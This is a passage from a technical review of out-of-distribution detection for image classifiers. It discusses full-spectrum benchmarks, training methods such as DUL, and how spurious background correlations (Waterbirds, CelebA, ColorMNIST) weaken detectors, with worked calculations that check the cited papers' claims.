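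The reversal has a simple explanation. AUROC for new classes is an average over two groups of known images, the ones the classifier gets right and the ones it gets wrong. ResNet-50 gets about 76% of ImageNet right. With the figures that Yang and colleagues report for each group, the softmax and the largest logit come out at

$$0.762 \times 86.9 + 0.238 \times 54.7 \approx 79.2$$

$$0.762 \times 86.3 + 0.238 \times 61.8 \approx 80.5$$

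The largest logit is slightly worse at separating correctly classified images from images of new classes. Its whole advantage in new-class detection comes from giving higher scores to images that the classifier gets wrong, which makes failure detection worse.

Based on their rule, Averly and Chao also suggest setting the threshold to accept 95% of the ID images that the classifier gets right, instead of 95% of all ID images. Correctly classified images usually have higher scores, so the threshold can be stricter. With this change, every detector they tested accepted fewer new-class images, and the softmax detector improved most.

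### A pathology laboratory

All three rules have a use in digital pathology, where software examines scanned slides of tissue. Suppose a laboratory has a classifier that sorts slides into healthy tissue and a few common tumours. The laboratory then buys a new scanner, which changes the colours of every slide. Occasionally, a slide also shows a rare tumour that was not in the training data.

Failure detection suits routine diagnosis, because the pathologist wants to see the slides that the classifier would get wrong, whether the cause is the scanner or the tumour. A researcher collecting examples of rare tumours needs new-class detection instead, to avoid searching through slides that only have odd colours. A company that sells the classifier to many hospitals may want full-spectrum detection, because a product that rejects every slide from an unfamiliar scanner is useless in a hospital that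 has one.

Suppose the new scanner produces 1,000 slides, 20 of them with rare tumours, and the classifier gets 800 of the others right. If the energy score behaved as it did on ImageNet-R, a threshold that caught 15 of the 20 tumours would also send about 490 correctly classified slides to the pathologist. The softmax score would send about 335. If the slides looked like the training data, either score would send about 150. These are rough estimates based on rates from photographs, and a change of scanner is probably milder than a change from photograph to cartoon, so a laboratory would have to measure its own rates.

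It would also have to check the classifier before evaluating the detector. If accuracy on the new scanner has collapsed, temporarily rejecting all its slides is correct under failure detection but a complete failure under full-spectrum detection.

### Results on the full-spectrum test

For the full-spectrum ImageNet test in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues kept the new classes of the standard test and added three sets of changed images to the known classes: 10,000 images sampled from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs of the same classes. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. For the softmax score on ResNet-50, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

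Even this understates the problem, because the known images in the test include 45,000 ordinary ones alongside about 50,000 changed ones. If the ordinary images keep their AUROC of 76.0%, the changed ones must have an AUROC of about 47% for the overall figure to be 60.8%. That is slightly below chance and close to the 48.0% that Yang and colleagues measured on ImageNet-R with other new classes.

The classifier's accuracy falls as well, from 76.2% on the ordinary images to 54.4% on all the known images together. By the same arithmetic, it gets only about 35% of the changed images right. So for roughly two-thirds of the changed images, the full-spectrum test rewards a detector for accepting a wrong label. This makes a low score hard to interpret, because some of the rejections the test penalises would protect a user.

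MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups and uses the groups for both classification and detection, had the smallest drop in AUROC, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best near-OOD result, 69.7%, came from combining a detector called SHE with a classifier trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training image. With ordinary training, SHE reached only 61.2%. AugMix also raised accuracy on the known images to 57.5%, so here it both made the classifier more robust and improved detection.

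### Does better detection cost accuracy?

Post-hoc detectors can withhold a classifier's answers but can't change them. Training a classifier for detection can change its answers, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Best of Both Worlds* that it often makes them worse. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with small ImageNet pictures as outliers and measured accuracy, in per cent, on test images with added random noise.

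| Training | FPR95 | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with softmax score | 42.0 | 96.1 | 87.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 6.6 | 96.0 | 72.6 |
| Energy score with outliers | 3.6 | 96.1 | 79.0 |
| DUL (their method) | 5.9 | 96.0 | 88.0 |

Outlier exposure barely lowers performance on clean images but lowers it by nearly 15 points on noisy ones, so a standard test would miss the drop. The measured gain in detection is probably inflated, because the six test sets include LSUN and iSUN, two sources from the old tests that low-level cues made easy.

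Zhang and colleagues explain the loss with a theorem. Let $L$ be the outlier-exposure penalty on images of new classes, which is smallest, at $\log K$, when the predictions are flat. Then

$$\text{error on changed images} \;\geq\; C - \sqrt{2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L] - \log K\big)} - 2d$$

Here the error is the average classification loss, $C$ is a constant for the given data and type of model, and $d$ measures how differently such models can behave on changed images of known classes and on images of new classes. As training pushes $L$ towards $\log K$, the square root approaches zero and the minimum error rises towards $C - 2d$. A network trained to make low-confidence predictions on images of new classes will therefore also make them on noisy images of dogs, unless it can distinguish the two.

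The theorem is useful only if $d$ is small, because a large $d$ can push the right-hand side below zero, and the bound then rules nothing out. Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ is limited because new classes vary so much that some will resemble changed images of known ones. But $d$ compares averages over all the images, so a few look-alikes aren't enough to make it small.

Their own results suggest that the conflict varies a lot. With a different set of outliers, outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 lost 7 points on noisy images instead of 15. On ImageNet-200 it lost only 0.1, and the worst method lost 1.5. The weight of the penalty also matters. In a separate series on CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.0005 cut FPR95 from 35.2% to 8.4% and raised the error on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. Increasing the weight a thousandfold, to the 0.5 that Hendrycks and colleagues had used, lowered FPR95 by less than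 3 more points but added another 5 points of error.

Decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) avoids flattening the predictions. The network's outputs describe a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With three classes, the parameters (90, 5, 5) and (18, 1, 1) both give average probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, but the second distribution is more spread out. DUL trains the network to spread the distribution on outliers while keeping the average prediction about the same, so the detector can use the spread while the classifier uses the average. On ImageNet-200, DUL had the best FPR95, 49.1%, and the best accuracy on noisy images, 75.6%. Full-spectrum detection also requires the detector to accept noisy images of known classes. The FPR95 doesn't measure this, because it compares new classes only with clean images.

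### Parts of objects and moving prototypes

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question with a method called CoOD, which starts from the idea that people recognise objects by their parts. A language model lists the visible parts of each known class, and CLIP locates them in the image. CoOD blurs everything outside a part before comparing the part with its description, which reduces the influence of the background. One score combines how well the image matches the class with how well the parts match their descriptions on average. A second score is for the arrangement of the parts. CoOD pairs points on the parts with points in a small set of training images and measures how well the positions line up. It adds the two scores and needs no training.

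For the hardest test, Liu and colleagues treated 314 ImageNet classes as known but showed them only in changed images, including sketches, paintings and cartoons. Ordinary photographs of the other 686 classes served as the unknowns. A detector that reacts to style would flag the sketches and accept the photographs, which is the wrong way round. CoOD reached an AUROC of 79.6% and an FPR95 of 58.1%. MCM, which applies the maximum softmax probability to CLIP's matches between an image and the class names, had 66.3% and 80.0%. Both use the same CLIP model, so CLIP's broad training can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues think the arrangement score explains it, which is plausible, since a sketched dog still has its head and legs in the usual places.

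On 104 classes from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and in clutter, CoOD's AUROC was 93.6%, below ODIN's 95.1%. CoOD is also slow, processing only 1.5 images a second, compared with 89 for MCM. A faster version that skips the search for parts processes 85 images a second, but it lost most of the gain on the hardest test, where its AUROC was 68.3%. In the pathology laboratory, the arrangement score would probably help little, because tissue has no fixed layout of parts.

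Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, let the detector adapt while it is in use. Their method, DART, keeps two prototypes, which are average feature vectors for known and unknown images. It splits the first batch of test images with the softmax score and averages each half. For every later image it measures the distances $d_{\text{known}}$ and $d_{\text{unknown}}$ to the two prototypes and computes

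$$S(x) = \frac{d_{\text{unknown}}}{d_{\text{known}} + d_{\text{unknown}}}$$

An image at distance 2 from the known prototype and 6 from the unknown one scores 0.75. DART uses this score to split each new batch into known and unknown images, then moves each prototype towards the average of its group. It does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because blur and noise damage different layers. If the prototypes seem to have changed places, it swaps them back.

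With ImageNet as the known classes and 15 types of corruption, DART had an average AUROC of 89.1% and an FPR95 of 19.2%, compared with 80.0% and 59.3% for ODIN, the next best method. But this was not the full-spectrum test, because Lee and colleagues corrupted the known and unknown images in the same way. The detector never had to accept a blurred dog while rejecting a sharp picture of something new. Half of each batch was also unknown, and in the main tests all the unknown images came from one dataset. The unknown prototype could therefore have learned to recognise that dataset, much like the fitted detectors that Lee and Kang tested. AUROC stayed above 91% with pairs of unknown datasets but dropped to 68.1% with all five together.

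The shared corruption matches conditions in the laboratory, where a new scanner changes how both healthy slides and rare tumours look. But tumours missing from the training data would make up far less than half of a batch. Lee and colleagues report that DART still works when only 1% of the images are unknown, provided that a start-up procedure first stabilises the prototypes. If the unknown slides show many different rare tumours, the test with all five datasets may be the better guide.

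## How do spurious correlations in training data make detection fail?

A detector can also fail on a picture whose colours, sharpness and style are familiar, such as the earlier example of a tractor in a cow pasture. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) describes this failure mathematically and tries to measure it.

### Core and spurious features

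In their model, two groups of hidden numbers determine an image:

$$x = \tau(z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{sp}})$$

The core features $z_{\text{core}}$, such as the shape of a bird's beak and claws, depend on the class, while the spurious features $z_{\text{sp}}$, such as the water behind a duck, depend on the environment. Ming and colleagues call these invariant and environmental features, respectively. The function $\tau$ turns both into pixels. A network receives only the pixels and the class label, so its training data doesn't label which features are core.

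An OOD input has the core features of a class the classifier was not trained on. If it also has spurious features from the training environments, it is a spurious OOD input. For a classifier that sorts waterbirds from landbirds, a boat on water is one example. If the input's surroundings are also new, as with a cat indoors, it is a non-spurious OOD input. Most standard test sets, such as images of house numbers, contain only non-spurious inputs.

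This division is separate from the one between near-OOD and far-OOD classes. A boat is far-OOD because it is very different in meaning from a bird, but most of the pixels in its photograph could have come from a training image.

### Birds, hair and coloured digits

The main experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting photographed birds onto scenes from the Places collection. Ming and colleagues varied the correlation $r$, the share of waterbirds shown on water, which equals the share of landbirds shown on land. At $r = 0.5$ the background gives no information about the bird, while at $r = 0.9$ it matches the bird's type nine times in ten. The spurious OOD inputs were land and water scenes from Places without birds, and the non-spurious ones came from LSUN, iSUN and the house numbers of SVHN.

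The second experiment uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The classifier has to separate grey hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious feature. In the published version, Ming and colleagues report 6,136 men and 1,262 women with grey hair, and 1,262 men and 6,136 women with other hair, which gives a correlation of 82.9%. The spurious OOD inputs are bald men, who share the gender that is correlated with grey hair but have no hair to classify.

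In the third, ColorMNIST, the classifier distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, both on coloured backgrounds. The 0s appear mostly on red or purple and the 1s mostly on green or pink. The spurious OOD inputs are other digits on the same four colours.

The experiments used the energy score and small networks (ResNet-18), trained four times per setting. The table gives percentages, with the standard deviation over the four runs after the ± sign. "Usual pairing" is the share of training images in which the spurious feature matches the class. The last column averages three test sets.

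| Data | Usual pairing | FPR95, spurious | AUROC, spurious | FPR95, non-spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50 | 59.9 ± 12.4 | 88.5 | 19.2 |
| Waterbirds | 70 | 74.2 ± 13.1 | 81.0 | 37.4 |
| Waterbirds | 90 | 74.4 ± 12.5 | 79.8 | 51.3 |
| CelebA | about 70 | 70.2 ± 1.8 | 83.3 | 12.1 |
| CelebA | about 80 | 71.3 ± 4.1 | 82.0 | 13.9 |
| ColorMNIST | 50 | 5.4 ± 1.8 | 98.3 | 0.2 |
| ColorMNIST | 70 | 13.5 ± 1.9 | 94.9 | 0.4 |
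| ColorMNIST | 90 | 30.5 ± 10.4 | 86.7 | 7.6 |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation makes both spurious and non-spurious OOD inputs harder to detect, and that spurious inputs are harder to detect than non-spurious ones at every correlation strength. On Waterbirds, FPR95 rose most steeply for iSUN, from 19.7% to 57.4% as the correlation strengthened.

To check that the background was responsible, Ming and colleagues looked at how the classifiers labelled the empty scenes. The classifiers labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird", which leaves 19.3% of the land scenes labelled "waterbird". A classifier that ignored backgrounds would label the same share of both kinds of scene "waterbird", so the background had a strong effect. But the researchers don't break these figures down by correlation, and without the figures for $r =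 0.5$ it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the training pictures. The networks had already been trained on other photographs, and may have associated water with waterbirds from the start.

The matching figure for CelebA is weaker evidence because baldness and grey hair both become more common with age. The classifiers labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired, but they may have responded to wrinkles, or to grey hair at the sides of the head, instead of gender. A comparison with bald women would have been useful.

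### How much of the difficulty comes from the correlation?

On Waterbirds, FPR95 on the spurious inputs rises by 14.5 points between $r = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$. With four runs and standard deviations of about 12 points, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 36, so the data are compatible with no effect. The rise on iSUN is much clearer, at 37.7 points with an interval from about 15 to 60.

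The spread on this dataset isn't always so large. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) reports an FPR95 of 60.4% on spurious inputs, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, for an ordinary Waterbirds classifier using the softmax score.

The first row of the table is a bigger problem for the causal reading. At $r = 0.5$ the background can't help the classifier, yet FPR95 is already 59.9% on spurious inputs, 41 points higher than on non-spurious ones. If the correlation caused this gap, the gap should grow with $r$, but it shrinks to 23 points at $r = 0.9$ because FPR95 rises faster on the non-spurious inputs.

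The likely reason is that the spurious scenes come from Places, which also supplied the training backgrounds. The house numbers, LSUN and iSUN come from other sources, and LSUN and iSUN were among the test sets that low-level cues made easy. So the comparison between spurious and non-spurious inputs also compares a familiar source of images with unfamiliar ones. Even a classifier that doesn't use backgrounds to predict labels might score an empty Places scene higher than a house number.

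The CelebA results add little on this point because FPR95 on bald men differs by 1.1 points between the two correlations, well within the variation between runs. Ming and colleagues didn't try a lower correlation because it would have left too few training images.

ColorMNIST is the best evidence that the correlation matters. The unknown digits have the same handwriting style and background colours as the known ones, and at a 50% pairing the detector rejects nearly all of them, with an FPR95 of 5.4%. As the correlation strengthens, FPR95 rises to 30.5%. This increase is far more than variation between runs can explain, and it is larger than the increase for non-spurious inputs. However, flat colours behind two digits are much simpler than real backgrounds.

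Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) also found an effect in a later test on Waterbirds, in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They raised the spurious correlation from 50% to 90% with two sizes of network, and detectors generally got worse. Performance fell most for scores computed from the classifier's outputs.

A correlation with backgrounds also makes house numbers harder to detect, possibly because it lowers the scores of some known birds. At $r = 0.9$, one training image in ten shows a bird on the wrong background, and a classifier that uses the background will be less confident about it. If the ID test images have the same mix, a threshold that accepts 95% of them has to accept at least half of the images with the wrong background. The threshold therefore has to be lower, which lets through more OOD inputs of every kind. Zohrabi and colleagues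 describe the same problem, in which an unknown object on a familiar background can get a higher softmax score than a known one on an unusual background.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor indicator of these detection failures. On Waterbirds, it fell only from 96.9% at $r = 0.5$ to 94.7% at $r = 0.9$. On ColorMNIST, it stayed at about 99.97% or higher throughout, even though FPR95 on the unknown digits rose more than fivefold.

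### Why a classifier can prefer the background

Ming and colleagues also prove that a classifier can rely on a spurious feature so heavily that some unknown objects get any confidence you like. Their proof uses a simplified model from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, with two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and Gaussian features:

$$z_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{core}},\, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2 I), \qquad z_{\text{sp}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

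The core mean and variance are the same in every environment $e$, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary with $e$. An "environment" here is a whole collection of pictures in which the background is correlated with the class, rather than the background itself (water or land), as it was in the experiments. One collection might come from sunny days and another from overcast ones.

The first step is to find the best classifier for any set of Gaussian features. Let $\phi$ be a feature vector with mean $y\,m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\eta$ be the share of images in class 1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class 1 are

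$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\phi + m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi + m) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\phi - m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi - m) + \log\tfrac{\eta}{1-\eta} = 2\,m^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi + \log\tfrac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The squared terms cancel, leaving a linear function of the features with weights $2\,\Sigma^{-1} m$. For the core features alone, the weights are $2\mu_{\text{core}}/\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, the same in every environment. This constancy inspired a family of training methods called invariance learning, which try to identify the core features by looking for features whose best weights don't change between environments.

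The next step (Lemma 2 in Ming and colleagues) shows how a spurious feature can pass the same test. Take a direction $p$ of length 1 and reduce all the spurious features to one number, $s = p^\top z_{\text{sp}}$. In environment $e$ this number has mean $y\,p^\top \mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, so its best weight is $2\,p^\top \mu_e / \sigma_e^2$. Now choose $p$ so that

$$\frac{p^\top \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

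The best weight on $s$ is then $2\beta$ in every environment, and $p$ is the "short-cut" direction. Finding $p$ requires solving one linear equation per environment, with one unknown per spurious feature. A solution always exists if the environments don't outnumber the spurious features and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent.

For example, suppose the spurious features are how blue and how bright the background is. In the first environment, $\mu_1 = (2, 3)$, so pictures of class 1 tend to be bluer and brighter. In the second, $\mu_2 = (2, -1)$, so they tend to be bluer but darker. Both variances are 1. Brightness predicts opposite classes in the two environments, so an invariance method will discard it. Blueness has a mean of 2 for class 1 in both, so $p = (1, 0)$ and $\beta = 2$, and the method can keep it. A third environment with $\mu_3 = (-1, 2)$, where class 1 is less blue,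 would reveal that blueness is also spurious, because no direction satisfies all three equations.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this more generally for linear models. If there are more environments than spurious features, every classifier that passes the invariance test ignores the spurious features, except in some degenerate cases. With fewer environments than spurious features, the best classifier that passes the test uses them. The second case seems far more likely in practice, because photographs have a huge number of possible spurious features and training sets usually cover few environments.

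A classifier that uses both the core features and the short-cut has log-odds

$$L(x) = \frac{2\,\mu_{\text{core}}^\top z_{\text{core}}}{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2} + 2\beta s + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Theorem 1 considers what happens when the object is unknown. Ming and colleagues assume that its features $z_{\text{out}}$ have no component along the core direction, so $\mu_{\text{core}}^\top z_{\text{out}} = 0$. The first term disappears, and the classifier's confidence in class 1 becomes

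$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(2\beta s + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)}}$$

Only the background is left in this formula. For any confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, one can solve for the background that produces it:

$$s = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)}$$

### A case with numbers

Let the classes be equally common, so that the last term of $L$ is zero. Let there be one core feature, with mean 1 for class 1, and let both standard deviations be 1. Keep $\beta = 2$ from the example, which gives $s$ a mean of 2 for class 1. The log-odds are then

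$$L = 2 z_{\text{core}} + 4s$$

Even with no bird in the picture, a background of $s = \tfrac{1}{4}\log 99 \approx 1.15$ is enough for 99% confidence in class 1. About 80% of class 1 backgrounds exceed that value, so confident mistakes are routine here.

The detector has to separate such pictures from real members of class 1. For a known object of class 1, $L$ has mean $2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2 = 10$ and variance $4 + 16 = 20$. For a spurious OOD input with a class 1 background, the core term is zero, so the mean is 8 and the variance is 16. The difference between a random known object and a random spurious input has mean 2 and variance 36, which gives

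$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{10 - 8}{\sqrt{20 + 16}}\right) = \Phi(0.33) \approx 63\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. To accept 95% of the known objects, the threshold has to be $10 - 1.645\sqrt{20} \approx 2.64$, and the share of spurious inputs above it is

$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{8 - 2.64}{4}\right) = \Phi(1.34) \approx 91\%$$

These figures come from ranking images by the log-odds of class 1. Ranking them by maximum softmax probability gives almost the same FPR95, because the log-odds rarely have the wrong sign.

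A stronger shortcut makes detection even harder. The known object adds 2 to the mean regardless of the background, while the variation due to backgrounds grows with $\beta$. At $\beta = 4$, AUROC falls to about 57% and FPR95 rises to about 93%.

Lemma 3, which Ming and colleagues take from Rosenfeld and colleagues, gives conditions under which the short-cut alone beats the core features alone:

$$\sigma_e \beta > \frac{\|\mu_{\text{core}}\|}{\sigma_{\text{core}}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\,\sigma_e \beta\, \frac{\|\mu_{\text{core}}\|}{\sigma_{\text{core}}} \geq \left|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right|$$

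The first condition requires the background to separate the classes better than the object does, relative to the noise in each. The second always holds when the classes are balanced. In the example, the first condition is $2 > 1$, so both hold. A classifier that uses only the object is wrong 15.9% of the time, one that uses only the background is wrong 2.3% of the time, and one that uses both is wrong 1.3% of the time. Training for accuracy will therefore favour the background, and adding the object improves accuracy by just one percentage point.

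### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves open

Real objects won't exactly satisfy the assumption that an unknown object has no component along the core direction. A boat's prow, for example, might look slightly like a beak. In the appendix, Ming and colleagues say that the theorem also holds if the unknown features are random, as long as they are independent of the class and the background. But their calculation uses the correct probabilities for such objects, whereas a trained classifier still multiplies the object's irrelevant features by the core weights.

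In the example, this hardly helps the detector. If the core component of unknown objects varies around zero with standard deviation 1, AUROC is about 62% and FPR95 about 88%. The assumption matters much more for the ideal classifier that uses only core features. Under the assumption, this classifier gives every unknown object a confidence of exactly 50%, and the softmax score detects all of them. With the random component, its AUROC is only about 64%, so ignoring the background wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

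The theorem also shows only that a suitable background exists, not that it will appear in real photographs. Suppose the short-cut is very weak, with $\beta = 0.01$ and everything else unchanged. The theorem still applies, but 99% confidence now requires $s \approx 230$, while typical class 1 backgrounds lie within a few units of zero. Almost any linear classifier that puts some weight on the background has inputs like this, even if that weight is harmless in practice. The example above is worrying because $\beta$ is large, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

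The theorem also doesn't prove that a deep network will learn the shortcut. It applies to the best linear classifier on given features with unlimited data, but a real network learns its features from a limited set of pictures. The labels of the empty Waterbirds scenes are better evidence that real networks use backgrounds.

### Scores from outputs and scores from features

The theorem is about confidence, so it applies directly to scores computed from the classifier's outputs, such as the softmax and energy scores. Scores computed from features may use more information. In the example, class 1 is centred at 1 on the core feature and 2 on the short-cut. Spurious inputs also average 2 on the short-cut but lie at 0 on the core feature, only one standard deviation from the centre. With just these two features, the Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of about 97%, no better than the softmax score.

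We can now add a third feature that has the same average for both kinds of bird but is 4 standard deviations higher for boats. It doesn't help separate waterbirds from landbirds, so the classifier gives it zero weight and the softmax score doesn't change. But the Mahalanobis distance includes it, and its FPR95 drops to about 6%. Feature-based scores can therefore detect unknown objects that confidence scores miss, as long as the network still represents what is different about those objects.

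Ming and colleagues compared spurious and non-spurious inputs at high correlations, with usual pairings making up 90% of ColorMNIST, 70% of Waterbirds and about 80% of CelebA. Each cell gives FPR95 in per cent, on spurious inputs first and then on non-spurious ones.

| Score | Computed from | ColorMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Outputs | 43.0 / 3.2 | 74.7 / 47.5 | 83.7 / 22.6 |
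| ODIN | Outputs | 38.1 / 1.9 | 77.3 / 34.1 | 81.1 / 11.5 |
| Energy | Outputs | 30.5 / 7.7 | 74.2 / 37.4 | 71.3 / 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | 15.0 / 0.04 | 69.4 / 0.8 | 78.8 / 2.3 |
| Gram matrices | Features | 4.3 / 0.05 | 58.3 / 0.7 | 81.2 / 3.1 |

On Waterbirds, switching from softmax to Mahalanobis distance cuts FPR95 by 46.7 points on non-spurious inputs but by only 5.3 points on spurious ones. Gram matrices do better than Mahalanobis distance on spurious inputs in two of the three datasets Ming and colleagues tested, although they say that Mahalanobis distance brings the most pronounced improvement. The published version of their paper leaves Gram matrices out of the comparison.

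Gram matrices do badly on CelebA, where their AUROC on bald men is 68.6%, about the same as the softmax score's 68.2%. The energy score has the lowest FPR95 there. In a plot of the features, bald men lie between the clusters for grey and non-grey hair and partly overlap with them, which may be why they are difficult to detect. The house numbers form a separate group.

The near-perfect results on non-spurious inputs may come partly from low-level cues. LSUN is one of the non-spurious test sets here, and in the resizing experiment the Gram-matrix detector lost its lead on it once the grain was gone. A detector that recognises an unfamiliar source of images would do well on all of these test sets, even without detecting that the birds are missing.

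The low-level explanation is less plausible for spurious inputs. Zohrabi and colleagues tested a larger network, ResNet-50, using features learned from other photographs and not retrained on the birds. At a 90% correlation, FPR95 on the empty scenes was 87.9% for the softmax score, 49.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 4.8% for nearest neighbours. The features therefore contained enough information to reject nearly all of the scenes, even though the softmax score failed to reject most of them.

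When Zohrabi and colleagues did retrain the features on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse, and the drop seemed largest for feature-based scores. This fits the three-feature example, since training a network to separate two kinds of bird does not favor keeping features the two share, even those that would distinguish birds from empty scenes.

But good general features don't always help. When the task was to separate blond from other hair on CelebA, every detector they tested, including nearest neighbours and their own method, accepted more than 93% of the bald men. The results may differ because an empty scene lacks the whole bird, while a portrait of a bald man still has a face, clothes and a background like those in training. Zohrabi and colleagues point out that CelebA's labels are also noisy, which adds to the difficulty.

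### Does training for invariance help?

If reliance on spurious features is the cause, training that discourages it should improve detection. In their appendix, Ming and colleagues tried five methods designed to make classifiers work in new environments:

- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final weights are best in every environment.
- Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in the classification loss between environments.
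- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the worst-performing combination of class and environment, such as landbirds on water.
- Domain-adversarial training (DANN) tries to learn features from which a second network can't predict the environment.
- Its conditional version (CDANN) does the same within each class.

The table gives FPR95 on spurious inputs with the energy score, again with standard deviations over four runs. The Waterbirds correlation was 70%.

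| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 ± 4.1 | 74.2 ± 13.1 |
| IRM | 70.1 ± 3.7 | 72.4 ± 13.3 |
| Group DRO | 68.8 ± 4.6 | 70.8 ± 11.5 |
| REx | 72.4 ± 3.2 | 73.8 ± 15.3 |
| DANN | 70.0 ± 7.5 | 72.8 ± 13.5 |
| CDANN | 69.9 ± 4.2 | 72.4 ± 14.2 |

Group DRO did best on both datasets, but it improved FPR95 by only 2.5 points on CelebA and 3.4 on Waterbirds, both less than the standard deviation between runs. Ming and colleagues conclude that spurious inputs remain hard to detect even with these methods, and that the results agree with their theory.

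The CelebA result supports the first conclusion fairly well, since the confidence interval for group DRO's improvement has an upper limit of about 10 points. The Waterbirds result is too noisy to conclude much from. Its interval runs from about 18 points worse to 25 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed a large benefit.

The results also agree with the theory less closely than they appear to. Ming and colleagues define the environments of Waterbirds as water and land. Within the water environment, both kinds of bird have water behind them, so the background can't separate them. But the shortcut in Lemma 2 requires a background that predicts the class within every environment. A direct test would use several collections of photographs, each with its own correlation between birds and backgrounds, and add collections until the shortcut failed in at least one of them.

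## Can a score read from a classifier find unknown classes?

Better image files and more varied backgrounds would cure some of the failures described so far. Li and colleagues argue that another would remain, because the usual scores don't measure whether an input is OOD. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling the known classes apart, so its features may leave out whatever distinguishes unknown objects from known ones.
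2. A feature score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images. The features of an unknown object can be close to them.
3. A logit score, such as the maximum softmax probability, measures how sure the classifier is about which known label fits. A known object can be ambiguous, and an unknown one can get a confident label.
4. Adjusting the score can't fix this, because the missing information is about OOD inputs and the classifier learned only from ID ones.

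They conclude that some detection errors are irreducible, and they call the whole approach "a wholly misspecified enterprise".

### What the features leave out

Their simplest demonstration uses a small network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It classified about 95% of test images correctly. When they used dogs as the unknown class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. In a plot of the features, the points for dogs almost entirely covered those for cats. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so training did not reward learning a finer distinction.

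Theory gives some reason to expect this. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point late in training, and the $K$ class means form a regular shape with only $K-1$ dimensions. With three classes the shape is a triangle, so a fully collapsed network would have only two directions in which to represent everything. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) considers networks trained on a single domain, meaning images of one general kind. It proves that their features retain no information about the domain if they keep everything relevant to the label and compress the rest as far as possible. Real networks don't reach this ideal. In the earlier experiments, detectors reacted strongly to grain, blur and drawing style, so the features must have kept a good deal of information about them.

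To measure what real features lack, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of images labelled ID or OOD, then tested it on new images from the same two sets. They took the features from four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches). The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. An ordinary detector never gets OOD labels, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as the upper limit for every feature score and the gap between it and 100% as irreducible error. On the harder datasets, even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate ID from OOD images.

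### A useful direction among hundreds

Even if the features contain the difference, a detector has to find it. Suppose a network has 512 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 on known images, and an unknown class differs from the known ones by 3 standard deviations along one direction only. A linear classifier that knows the direction has an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 98\%$$

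The Mahalanobis distance adds up squared deviations over all 512 directions. The unknown class raises the average sum by $3^2 = 9$, but the random variation in the other directions is much larger. The difference between an unknown image's sum and a known image's sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4 \times 512 + 4 \times 9} \approx 46$, so the AUROC is only about $\Phi(9/46) \approx 58\%$.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in real features. They pooled the ID and OOD features and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. Picking the best of four settings on the test data inflates the result a little,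 but probably not by 10 points.

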